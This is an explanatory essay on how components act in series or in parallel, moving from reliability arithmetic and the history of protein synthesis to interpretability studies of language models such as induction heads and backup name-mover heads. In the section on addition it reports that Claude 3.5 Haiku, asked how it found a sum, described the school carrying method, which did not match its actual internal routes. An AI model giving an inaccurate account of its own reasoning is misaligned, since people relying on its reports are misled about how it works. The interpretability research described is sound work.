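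A series is also fragile. If the outcome needs every step, and the steps fail independently, the chance of success is the product of the steps' reliabilities:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If five steps each work 90% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). For the chain to work 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 98% of the time. If the only cause of failure is instead a power cut that stops all five steps together, the chain works 90% of the time, just like each step. The rule also applies to the two lamp switches, since the lamp needs both, so engineers can speak of a "series system" in which no component influences any other.

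In a simple series, the slowest step, called the *rate-limiting step*, sets the speed of the whole. Suppose three stations on an assembly line can handle 60, 20 and 40 items an hour. The line produces 20 an hour because of the second station. Speeding up the first station only lengthens the queue in front of the second. Doubling the speed of the second doubles the output to 40, and beyond that the third station becomes the limit. The first item takes the sum of the times at each station, 1 + 3 + 1.5 = 5.5 minutes, and after that one comes off the line every 3 minutes. In real chemical pathways, several steps can share control of the rate, because many reactions run in both directions and products may slow the enzymes that make them.

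Rate limits also affect how we test for a series. Slowing the first station from 60 items an hour to 50 has no effect on output if another station is slower still. Someone who made only small changes would conclude that the first station plays no part, even though stopping it would stop the line. Attribution scores in neural networks have the same weakness because they estimate a causal connection from the effect of a very small change.

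### How biologists found the steps of protein synthesis

Biologists seldom see a whole series at once. They usually know one end and reason towards the other. Philosophers of science call it *forward chaining* when biologists reason from an early stage to what could happen next, and *backward chaining* when they reason from a late stage to what must have come just before. The standard example is protein synthesis, which two groups of scientists approached from opposite ends in the 1950s.

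Molecular biologists worked forward from DNA. After 1953 they knew that it was a long double strand carrying a sequence of four kinds of chemical base, and such a sequence could serve as a template. But in animal and plant cells the DNA stays in the nucleus while most protein forms outside it, so something had to carry the sequence out. RNA was the obvious candidate, since it resembles DNA chemically and occurs in both places.

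Biochemists worked backward from the finished protein, which is a chain of amino acids. Joining amino acids takes energy, so some earlier step had to supply it. By following radioactive amino acids through broken-up cells, Paul Zamecnik and colleagues in Boston found that enzymes first activate each amino acid and attach it to a small RNA molecule. Francis Crick, reasoning forward from the template, had already proposed that each amino acid needs an adaptor, because amino acids don't fit directly onto the template's bases. The small RNA turned out to be this adaptor and is now called transfer RNA. In 1960 and 1961 several laboratories showed that the template is a short-lived *messenger* RNA, separate from the ribosome, the structure on which proteins form. Many had assumed that the template was the RNA built into the ribosome.

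The resulting chain runs from DNA to messenger RNA to protein, with the activated amino acids entering at the last step. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei did something very close to a mediation test. They added artificial RNA made of a single repeated base to an extract of bacteria, and got a protein chain made of a single repeated amino acid. The product's sequence depended on the RNA they supplied, whatever the bacteria's own DNA contained. DNA and messenger RNA are in series for a protein's sequence, but not for everything about it. For instance, other stretches of DNA code for parts of the ribosome and so affect how fast the protein forms.

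Biochemists can also find the order of a series by disabling one of its steps. If a mutation disables one enzyme in a metabolic pathway, the substance just before the block tends to build up, and supplying the substance just after it restores the end product.

### Pathways and cascades

Biologists speak of pathways and cascades much more often than of series. On Ross's account, a pathway is a sequence of causal steps along which something flows, such as a nutrient or a nerve signal, and the term stresses what connects to what and leaves out most of the detail. A cascade begins with a trigger, amplifies at each step, and is hard to stop once it has started. In blood clotting, for example, damage to a vessel sets off a sequence of enzymes, each producing a larger amount of the next.

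Neither a pathway nor a cascade is quite the same as a series. A pathway may branch, as a food web does, and it needs something that flows. The gears of a watch are in series for the movement of the hands, but nothing travels from the first gear to the last. Ross points out that biologists can study pathways with dyes and radioactive tracers because something flows through them, whereas these tools would be useless in a watch. A cascade needs a gain above one, so the five steps that each halve a signal are in series but do not form a cascade. A cascade can also fan out, as when an earthquake causes fires, collapsed bridges and flooding from broken pipes.

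Ross argues that pathways and cascades are not mechanisms, at least if "mechanism" has a definite meaning. For Ross, a mechanism consists of lower-level parts that together produce the behaviour of a larger whole, and describing it takes a good deal of detail about how the parts push, bind or open one another. Descriptions of pathways leave that detail out. Cascades need not run from parts to whole. For example, a traumatic experience can alter which genes are active, which is an effect of the whole on its parts. Ross objects that if philosophers call all of these mechanisms, then "mechanism" just means "causal system", and it is trivial that causal explanations cite mechanisms.

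Carl Craver and Lindley Darden had earlier accused people who explain by pathways of "chainology", a fascination with the links of a chain that neglects how the links work. Ross replies that such explanations often succeed because they leave out that detail. Nearly all species share the ten steps of glycolysis, but they don't all use the same enzymes, so an explanation that named the enzymes would cover only some species.

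Glennan (2025), in *On Mechanisms, Pathways, and their Models*, answers that Ross mixes features of the world with features of descriptions. A textbook may describe protein synthesis in more or less detail than the circulation of the blood, but neither process is itself more detailed than the other. Under the minimal definition of a mechanism, a cascade is a kind of mechanism that differs from others in its organisation. Glennan argues that "pathway" is ambiguous, since it can mean either a network of places, like roads or blood vessels, or a journey, such as the series of changes by which cholesterol becomes a steroid hormone. A journey is a mechanism because it is a process, whereas a road network is inactive and so is not a mechanism, even though it helps to explain how people get to work. This also answers the charge of triviality, since it shows that some things that matter to causal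 explanations are not mechanisms.

Glennan seems right that detail belongs to descriptions. But Ross's point about glycolysis still holds because it concerns what explains well, and Glennan largely accepts it. To explain how a patient caught a virus, it can be enough to trace the chain of contacts back to the first case. But to explain why one exposed person fell ill and another did not, we need to know how the virus spreads. Ross concedes that distinguishing the kinds of causal system matters more than what we call them. The remaining dispute is mostly about the word "mechanism", and on the minimal definition a metabolic pathway is a mechanism whose parts are largely in series.

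The distinction between roads and journeys is more useful than the dispute that produced it. Glennan counts a *connectome*, a map of all the connections in a nervous system, as a network of places. A diagram of a neural network's layers is similar. It shows the roads influence can take, but we have to intervene on the network to find out which ones it does take.

### The induction circuit

The best-known series in a language model has two steps and lets the model continue a sequence that has occurred before. If "Priya Raman" appears in a text and "Priya" appears again later, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Raman" next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found it in small transformers with attention layers but no layers of ordinary neurons, and described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

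To see how it works, we need slightly more detail about attention heads. For the current token a head computes a list of numbers called a *query*, and for every token so far it computes a *key* and a *value*. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies to the current position. Treating each name as a single token, the circuit works like this:

1. At "Raman", a head in the first layer attends to the token just before and adds to Raman's residual stream a record that this token was "Priya".
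2. At the second "Priya", a head in the second layer computes a query that matches keys containing that record. The best match is at "Raman".
3. The second head copies "Raman" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next token.

The first head is called a *previous-token head* and the second an *induction head*. The first head copies information about each token to the next position, where the second head uses it in its keys. "Priya" therefore matches the token that followed the earlier "Priya", rather than the earlier "Priya" itself. The circuit doesn't depend on learned associations between names, and the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied could continue even repeated sequences of random tokens. A model with a single attention layer can't contain this circuit, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use each other's output.

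*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test of how complete this account is. The model had two layers of eight heads each, and two of the heads looked like induction heads. Its *loss*, which is lower when its predictions are better, was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads ran on unrelated text. The experimenters then gave the induction heads the right text, but only along the routes in the simple account, where keys come from the previous-token head, and queries and values come straight from the tokens. This recovered 35% of the difference. Restricting only the keys to their route recovered 79%, compared with 90% for only the values and 51% for only the queries.

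The simple account therefore leaves out a lot. The induction heads also used the output of other first-layer heads, and they matched on the last few tokens rather than just one. When the experimenters allowed for this, they recovered 86 to 91%. The two heads can still be in series despite the low figure, because a series only requires the previous-token head to act through the induction heads, which may have any number of other inputs. The direct test would be to hold the induction heads fixed and see whether changing the previous-token head still affects the prediction.

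The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) studied 34 transformers and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. They proposed that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better as a text goes on, including by loose matches such as a word and its translation. They rate their evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models but mainly correlational in large ones. They define an induction head by what it does on repeated random text, so finding one in a large model does not by itself show that a previous-token head feeds it.

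### From Dallas to Austin

A series can also link facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model might have identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

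To find out, the team replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features from a form of transcoder and traced the influences between them. They grouped related features by hand and got a graph with two chains that meet at the answer:

Dallas → Texas → say "Austin"

capital → say a capital → say "Austin"

They then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those for "Austin", but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital and left the Texas features almost unchanged. The two chains are therefore separate until the final step.

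In one experiment, the team took the California features from a similar question about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the question about Dallas and activated the California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap shows that the answer depends on which state is active in the middle of the chain, but not that Dallas affects the answer *only* through the state. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a "shortcut" runs alongside the two-step route. The swap can still succeed because a strong enough push on the state features can outweigh a direct route from Dallas. To measure the shortcut, one would change "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the question but hold the state features at Texas. If the two steps were strictly in series, the probability of "Austin" would stay exactly the same. Any shift towards "Sacramento" would be due to other routes. Because of the shortcut,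 this is a partial series, like the one with a share of six-sevenths, although nobody has measured the share here.

The example was also a favourable one, as Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *ADAG* (2026), a different team traced almost the same question in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a method that groups and labels features automatically. Intervening on the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" to 53%, whereas intervening on groups that hardly mattered left it at about 96%. Intervening on a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93%. This looks like a blocked metabolic pathway, where the substance before the block builds up, and one would expect it if the model finds the state first and the capital second. The "Dallas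 Texas" group is less informative, because if it combines the city and the state, nobody can tell from that node whether one leads to the other.

The order of the layers makes this kind of series harder to learn. If the model finds "Texas" in layer 20, it can't then use a fact about Texas that is stored only in layer 10. The model may therefore need the same fact in an early layer, for questions where it is the first step, and again in a later layer, for questions where it is the second. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports this, reporting that transformers seem to have to learn each fact twice to answer two-step questions directly, but only once if they write out the intermediate answer.

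### Layers in order but not in series

A transformer's layers run one after another, but removing one from the middle usually does little damage, which suggests that they are not in series. If they were, removing one ought to be disastrous, like removing a station from an assembly line. In 2016 Andreas Veit and colleagues found that they could delete single layers from image-recognition networks with a running sum like the residual stream and lose little accuracy, while deleting one from a network without such a sum ruined it. For language models, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that skipping a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers does little harm, except near the beginning and the end.

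The residual stream explains how this is possible. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the stream is a single number *x*, that the first layer adds *a* times what it reads, and that the second adds *b* times what it reads. The result is

*x*(1 + *a*)(1 + *b*) = *x*(1 + *a* + *b* + *ab*)

Each term on the right is a route from input to output. The 1 bypasses both layers, *a* and *b* each go through one layer, and *ab*, the only series, goes through both. If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the total is 1.21, of which the series contributes 0.01. Elhage and colleagues analyse attention-only transformers by expanding them into routes in this way.

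Skipping, swapping and running layers side by side are different tests, and the same numbers show how:

| Change | Result for *a* = *b* = 0.1 | Result for *a* = 1, *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 6 |
| Skip the first layer | 1.10 | 3 |
| Swap the layers | 1.21 | 6 |
| Let both read the original *x* | 1.20 | 4 |

Skipping a layer removes both its own contribution and its influence on later layers, so the damage mixes the two. Swapping the layers makes no difference in either column, even though the route through both layers contributes 2 out of 6 in the second. Ideal amplifiers in a chain are interchangeable for the same reason. Real layers are not this simple, but a network that still works after a swap may still have layers in series. The last row is the best test because it keeps both contributions and cuts only the arrow between the layers. *Deja Vu* (2023), a study of how to speed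 up language models, reports that running pairs of layers in parallel preserved accuracy on a range of tasks, and that randomly skipping a quarter of the layers was not catastrophic either.

This shows that neighbouring layers often depend on each other only slightly. But small dependences add up, so this does not necessarily mean that all the layers could run side by side. If ten layers each add 0.1 times what they read, an input of 1 becomes 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59 when they run in sequence, but 2.00 when they all read the original input.

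Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured these dependences. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on maths word problems, skipped one layer at a time, and recorded how much the contribution of each later layer changed. These contributions changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but little when it was in the second half. Yet the late layers mattered about as much to the final prediction as the early ones. So the late layers come one after another but act largely in parallel, each adjusting the answer without relying much on the adjustments before it. They also mostly affected only the current prediction, since skipping them only on earlier tokens hardly changed the predictions for later tokens.

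Csordás and colleagues go further and doubt that these models solve problems by composing intermediate results at all. Harder maths problems, and questions that need more steps, did not make the models rely more on later layers. This is compatible with the route from Dallas to Austin, because a model could carry out a two-step series within its first half and, on questions with more steps, might take a shortcut or answer wrongly instead of running a longer series. The team's data are consistent with this. When they removed a layer's output from the input of just one later layer, they found a few pairs of layers with strong direct effects, often far apart, and took some of these to be circuits like the induction heads. Even in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, most second-layer heads made no substantial use of what the first-layer heads had written.

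The main experiments used ten maths problems, and the comparisons of difficulty used 20 examples at each level, so they could easily have missed a rare long series. The transformer architecture does not seem to prevent long series either. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths, later steps of a calculation did use later layers.

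## Parallel

Two ovens in a bakery are in parallel, because both contribute to the day's bread and neither needs anything from the other. In general, components are in parallel when they affect an outcome by routes that do not pass through one another. We can again test for this by intervening. A and B are in parallel for an outcome C if

- changing A changes C while we hold B fixed, for at least one value of B;
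- changing B changes C while we hold A fixed, for at least one value of A; and
- changing either one does not change the other.

The words "at least one value" allow for components that matter only in some circumstances. If each oven can bake the whole order, switching one off makes no difference while the other is on, but stops the baking if the other is off.

Under this definition, the outcome may require both components or only one. The two switches on one wire to a lamp are parallel, although both must be on for the lamp to light. Two switches on separate wires are also parallel, but either one can light the lamp. Both cases have the same causal graph but differ in the rule that determines the lamp's state from the switches. Parallel components also need not act at the same time. For example, a letter on Monday and a phone call on Friday can be parallel routes to getting a bill paid.

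### Copies, substitutes, specialists and sums

People use "parallel" for several arrangements that behave differently when a part fails. In *redundancy*, a system has more copies of a part than the job needs. The copies may all run at once, like the engines of an aircraft that can fly on one engine, or one may be kept in reserve, like a spare tyre.

In *degeneracy*, parts with different structures can do the same job, at least under some conditions. The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that this is common in living things. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026), which trains circuits to recover from damage, borrows their example of cells that can get energy from food with or without oxygen. A molecule of glucose yields roughly fifteen times as much usable energy with oxygen, but a shortage of oxygen stops only the pathway that needs it, whereas identical copies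 tend to fail for the same reasons. For glucose, both pathways begin with glycolysis, so a block there stops both.

In a *division of labour*, each route does something the others do not, as when one part of the visual system handles colour and another handles motion. If a route is lost, the system loses a particular ability. In plain *summation*, each route adds more of the same thing. The heat from ten identical electric heaters is the sum of their outputs, however they are arranged, so it passes Wimsatt's tests and the heaters are close to being an aggregate. Adding a fuse that blows when more than eight are running would bring back some organisation.

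The same pair of parts can fit several of these descriptions, depending on which outcome we are explaining. Our two eyes are nearly redundant for reading a page, but we need both to judge depth by comparing two slightly different images.

### Reliability

If any one of several routes is enough, the outcome fails only when every route fails. When the failures are independent, the chance of success is

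*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If three independent parallel routes each work 90% of the time, the probability of the outcome is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, compared with 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for three such components in series. The parallel formula applies only when one working route is enough. If the outcome needs at least two of the three routes, the probability is 0.972, and if it needs all three, the probability is about 0.73, the same as in series.

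A shared cause of failure, even a rare one, can make parallel routes much less reliable. Suppose a single event disables all three routes 1% of the time. The chance of success is then 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.989, so failures rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 11 in 1,000. A fourth route would hardly help, because the shared event causes nearly all the remaining failures. In 1989 an airliner bound for Chicago lost all three of its hydraulic systems when its tail engine broke apart. Any one of them could have kept the controls working, but their pipes ran close together in the tail.

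### What single and double ablations show

Suppose an outcome has a value of 10 when A and B both work and 0 when neither does. Removing one component, removing both, or starting with neither and restoring one gives different results depending on how the routes combine:

| How the routes combine | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Gain from restoring only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
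| Both needed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| They add (6 and 4) | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

We can summarise the losses by subtracting the sum of the two single losses from the loss when both routes are removed. The result is −10 when the outcome needs both routes, +10 when either is enough, and 0 when their contributions add. A series gives the same losses as two parallel routes that are both needed, since closing both the mill and the bakery loses no more bread than closing either one. We need the mediation test to distinguish these two arrangements.

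Single ablations miss interchangeable routes because they test only whether the outcome needs one component while everything else still works. Philosophers call such cases *overdetermination*, which *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes as a cause contributing to an effect without being necessary for it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that neural networks are full of such causes, because many neurons in a layer are likely to have similar effects. Testing every combination of components would reveal them, but even GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million triples.

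The last column of the table suggests a method that needs less computation. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the three rows AND, OR and ADDER gates. They search for important connections twice, once by corrupting connections in a normal run and once by restoring connections in a corrupted run. Corrupting finds all the AND connections but misses some or all of the OR connections, and restoring does the reverse. Both find the ADDER connections, so a connection that only restoring finds is an OR connection. Attribution based on slopes in a normal run finds no OR connections, because a small change to one of two interchangeable routes has no effect.

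In GPT-2 small, connections into the same OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND gates combined heads with different functions. This makes sense if the OR connections are substitutes and the AND connections divide a task between them. However, the sorting depends on the cut-off used in each search. If the corrupting search keeps more connections, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues keep the same number in both searches, which is reasonable but rather arbitrary.

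Interchangeable connections also make it hard to recognise degeneracy in a network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that when the inputs vary, a circuit search returns structurally different circuits that do the same job. The network may have several ways of doing that job, or the circuits may be pieces of a single larger one, because a search that needs only one connection from each OR gate may return a different one each time. In support of the second explanation, Chen and colleagues found that circuits from repeated searches differed less when they added the restoring step.

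Researchers do not agree on which pattern of losses indicates redundancy. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) trained ten small networks to sort and ablated a chosen set of components in each. Ablating the components one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 43.8 points for ablating them together. Many small losses might add up to a large joint loss, so the average single loss is the wrong comparison. In one network, though, single ablations raised accuracy slightly on average, while the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero. The single effects cannot add up to that loss, so this network had components that could substitute for one another.

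*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. Ablating two features from the same biological pathway together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three had 0.59 times the sum. The study calls this redundancy, but if the features were spare copies of each other, the ratio should be above 1. A ratio below 1 means that the effects overlap, as they do when an outcome needs both features or when one acts through the other. The study also infers from the lack of ratios above 1 that Geneformer does not require several signals to converge. This seems mistaken, because such a requirement would push the ratio below 1.

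### Two pathways for light and dark

The eye provides one of the clearest experiments on parallel pathways in the brain. Light receptors in the retina pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to the ganglion cells whose fibres run to the brain. ON bipolar cells become active when the light gets brighter, and OFF bipolar cells when it gets darker. The same receptors can feed both:

receptors → ON cells → brain

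receptors → OFF cells → brain

The two synapses differ chemically, so a drug can block just one pathway. Working with isolated eyes of mudpuppies (a kind of salamander) and rabbits, Slaughter and Miller had found that a drug called APB temporarily silences the ON cells but leaves the OFF cells working. Schiller (1982), in *Central connections of the retinal ON and OFF pathways*, then used APB to trace how each pathway affects cells in the brain.

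Schiller, Sandell and Maunsell (1986), in *Functions of the ON and OFF channels of the visual system*, next tested what an animal can see without the ON pathway. They trained rhesus monkeys to detect visual stimuli and tell them apart, and then injected APB into the eye. The monkeys became much worse at detecting spots brighter than the background, but not at detecting darker ones. Their sensitivity to contrast also fell sharply. Their perception of shape, colour, flicker, movement and depth was only mildly impaired, although they took longer.

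The result fits a division of labour in which one pathway signals brightening and the other darkening. Blocking one would have done little harm if the pathways were spare copies, and the monkeys would have missed the dark spots too if seeing anything required both. For shapes and colours, the OFF pathway seems to be a slower but adequate substitute, perhaps because the edges of a bright object also darken parts of the retina as the eye moves. Schiller and colleagues concluded that having two pathways lets an animal respond equally fast to light and dark. A single pathway would have to signal one of them by firing less, and a cell that is already firing slowly has little room to do so.

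Blocking only the OFF pathway would have been a good companion experiment, but there was no equally selective drug for it. *Evaluation of micro Electroretinograms Recorded with Multiple Electrode Array*, a later study of isolated retinas, reports that the OFF responses grew stronger after a form of APB abolished the ON responses. Adding a second drug, PDA, then abolished the OFF responses as well. The ON pathway therefore seems to suppress the OFF pathway a little, so the two are not perfectly parallel.

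The two pathways also separate later in very dim light. Signals from the rods, the receptors for night vision, mostly pass through a single type of ON bipolar cell before dividing between the pathways. A drug that blocks ON bipolar cells should therefore weaken both pathways at night.

### Why reaction times cannot always settle it

Without a suitable drug, psychologists have often tried to tell serial from parallel processing by timing people's answers. In a famous experiment from 1966, Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise between one and six digits, showed them another digit, and had them indicate whether it was on the list. The average reaction time rose in a straight line:

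time ≈ 397 + 38*n* milliseconds

Here *n* is the number of digits on the list. Sternberg concluded that people compare the new digit with the memorised ones one at a time, at 38 milliseconds each. Because the slope was the same for "yes" and "no" answers, he also concluded that they go through the whole list even after finding a match. If they stopped at the match, they would check about half the list on average before answering "yes".

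In the early 1970s James Townsend showed that parallel processing can also produce the slope, if all the comparisons start together but share a fixed capacity. Comparing six digits side by side would take no longer than comparing one if each comparison ran at full speed, but sharing capacity slows them down. With three digits, each comparison starts at a third of full speed, and on average the first one finishes after 38 milliseconds. The other two then run at half speed, and one of them finishes 38 milliseconds later. The last runs at full speed and takes another 38. The total is 114 milliseconds, the same as if the comparisons had run one after another.

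Here each comparison takes a random time, and its chance of finishing in the next moment doesn't depend on how long it has already run. Under this assumption, the serial and parallel accounts predict the same full distribution of reaction times, so more data of this kind could never separate them. Sternberg's straight line does count against some parallel accounts. If each comparison ran at full speed however many ran at once, three comparisons would on average take 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.8 times as long to finish as one, and the line would flatten as the list grew.

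A better design slows each of two processes separately, for example by blurring one of two items. Suppose each process takes 100 milliseconds normally and 150 when slowed:

| Arrangement | Neither slowed | Only A slowed | Only B slowed | Both slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 200 | 250 | 250 | 300 |
| Side by side, must wait for both | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Side by side, either is enough | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 |

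We can then subtract the two single delays from the joint delay, as with ablations. The result is 0 for the serial arrangement, −50 when the person must wait for both processes, and +50 when either is enough. The test works only if slowing one process doesn't affect the other, which may well not hold if they share capacity. Townsend and Mario Fifić applied it to memory search in 2004. The timing of the stimuli mattered, but some people also showed the serial pattern and others the parallel one, so the answer to Sternberg's question may differ from person to person.

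### Two routes to a sum

In a trained network, researchers can look for parallel routes directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features responds to the rough size of the two numbers and activates features for a sum of around 92. Another group responds to the last digits, 6 and 9, and activates features for a sum that ends in 5. Together, the two groups produce the answer 95.

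The rough route only needs to narrow the sum to a range of ten numbers, such as 88 to 97, because exactly one number in any such range ends in 5. It must still allow for the carry, since a range of 80 to 89 would give 85 instead of 95.

The two routes divide the labour, since neither can find the answer alone. Damaging the last-digit route should produce answers of about the right size with the wrong last digit, while damaging the rough route should produce answers of the wrong size with the right last digit. A researcher who recorded only whether each answer was right would miss this difference, and the routes would look as if they were in series, because losing either would make the answers wrong and losing both would be little worse. When asked how it had found the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, so its description was no guide to the routes.

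Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a finer split in a model that does addition to work out the right month. The model computes several remainders of the sum at once. For 6 + 8 = 14, the remainder is 0 on division by 2, 4 on division by 5, and 4 on division by 10. The remainders for 2 and 5 together determine the one for 10, so some of these routes could stand in for others, whether or not the model uses them that way. Goodfire tested whether the model relies on the remainders by strengthening all of them together, far beyond their natural level. This is evidence about the group, but it cannot show which remainders are needed.

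### The backup heads of GPT-2 small

The best-known parallel components in a language model were found by accident. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct answer is "Mary", the *indirect object*, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of cases. The team measured this preference by the difference between the two names' *logits*, which averaged 3.56. Logits are the scores a model gives possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities.

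They traced influence backward from the answer and arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Its main stages are in series:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Others use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. *Name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Each stage has several heads in parallel. To check that they had found all the name movers, the team ablated the three main ones together by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences with other names. This should have ruined the model's answers, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

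Other heads had made up for the loss. The team picked the eight with the largest direct effect on the answer after the ablation and called them *backup name-mover heads*. They were not exact copies of the originals. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured the subject, "John". On this evidence, most of the backups seem closer to degeneracy than to redundancy.

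Wang and colleagues pointed out that a circuit can perform well and still be incomplete. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough for the task, a researcher could find one, show that it performs the task, and never notice the other. They therefore proposed a stricter test, in which the circuit and the full model should still behave alike when any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. Their own circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference but failed this test. For the worst sets they found, the logit differences of the circuit and the model were as much as 3.09 apart.

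They guessed that the backups came from *dropout*, a training method that switches off units at random so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and later layers of neurons suppressed the answer less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout is therefore not necessary for the effect, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

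### Self-repair that is not a backup

By 2024, researchers called any such compensation *self-repair*, and it was becoming clear that much of it did not come from spare parts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text and measured

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's own direct contribution

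If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was found in many later heads, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Some self-repair is a side effect of *LayerNorm*, which divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size before the transformer computes its final logits. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions slightly larger. If the logits grow by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by 0.3 even though no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this explains up to about 30% of self-repair, but they treat the figure as rough.

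Another source of self-repair is a later component that partly cancels the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. If we ablate the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1, and the difference looks like repair. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that behave like this, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on Wang and colleagues' task to two heads that oppose the name movers.

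Findings from 2026 differ on how much is left for real backups to explain. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for heads whose importance grows once other heads are gone. It ablates each candidate once with the main name movers present and once with them ablated, then compares the two effects. In the paper's version of the task, ablating the three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating them together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

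The method of Gong and colleagues ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method that uses only the intact model. The method did no better than chance when they first ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular name movers. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can score the same as an irrelevant component on every measure of single components in the intact model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) similarly reports that, for induction heads in six models, ablating whole groups of heads reveals redundancy that tests of single heads miss.

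Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that the apparent backups were active all along. They study how four language models judge statements true or false. Every statement has a partner with the opposite answer, so the experimenters can move an important neuron gradually from its normal value (*λ* = 1) to its value on the partner (*λ* = −1). At *λ* = 0 it no longer favours either answer. They then measure how much a later component contributes to the right answer. A backup that switches on after a loss should do nothing until *λ* falls to some level and then start to help. They found something closer to a straight line:

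contribution = *a* + *γλ*

With invented values of *a* = 1 and *γ* = −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal run, +1 when the neuron's signal is gone, and +4 when the signal is reversed. The component opposes the right answer in the normal run, and this opposition gradually shrinks as the neuron is ablated. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of *λ* also predicted the results at values in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach on the indirect-object task followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

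There is good evidence that many compensating components respond to the signal before anyone ablates it. The evidence for this as a general account of self-repair is weaker, because Ahmad and colleagues used one main task and chose components whose outputs related to truth or falsity, and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 did not fit. A straight-line response does not rule out substitutes either, since a component can compensate by doing slightly more whenever another does slightly less, without suddenly switching on.

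Components also seem to oppose each other commonly in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. When they varied the strength of the previous layer's contribution, the correction varied with it. Ablating a layer in such a model would therefore also remove the next layer's correction, and this would look like self-repair. But GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the original backup heads.

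### Does a backup belong to the mechanism?

Whether a backup counts as a component depends on the phenomenon we want to explain. A head that did nothing when GPT-2 small wrote "Mary" on one ordinary run is not a component in the explanation of that run, but it is essential to explaining why the model still writes "Mary" after we ablate its name movers. Wang and colleagues' stricter test assumes the broader phenomenon, because it requires a circuit to match the model under every ablation as well as when the model is intact.

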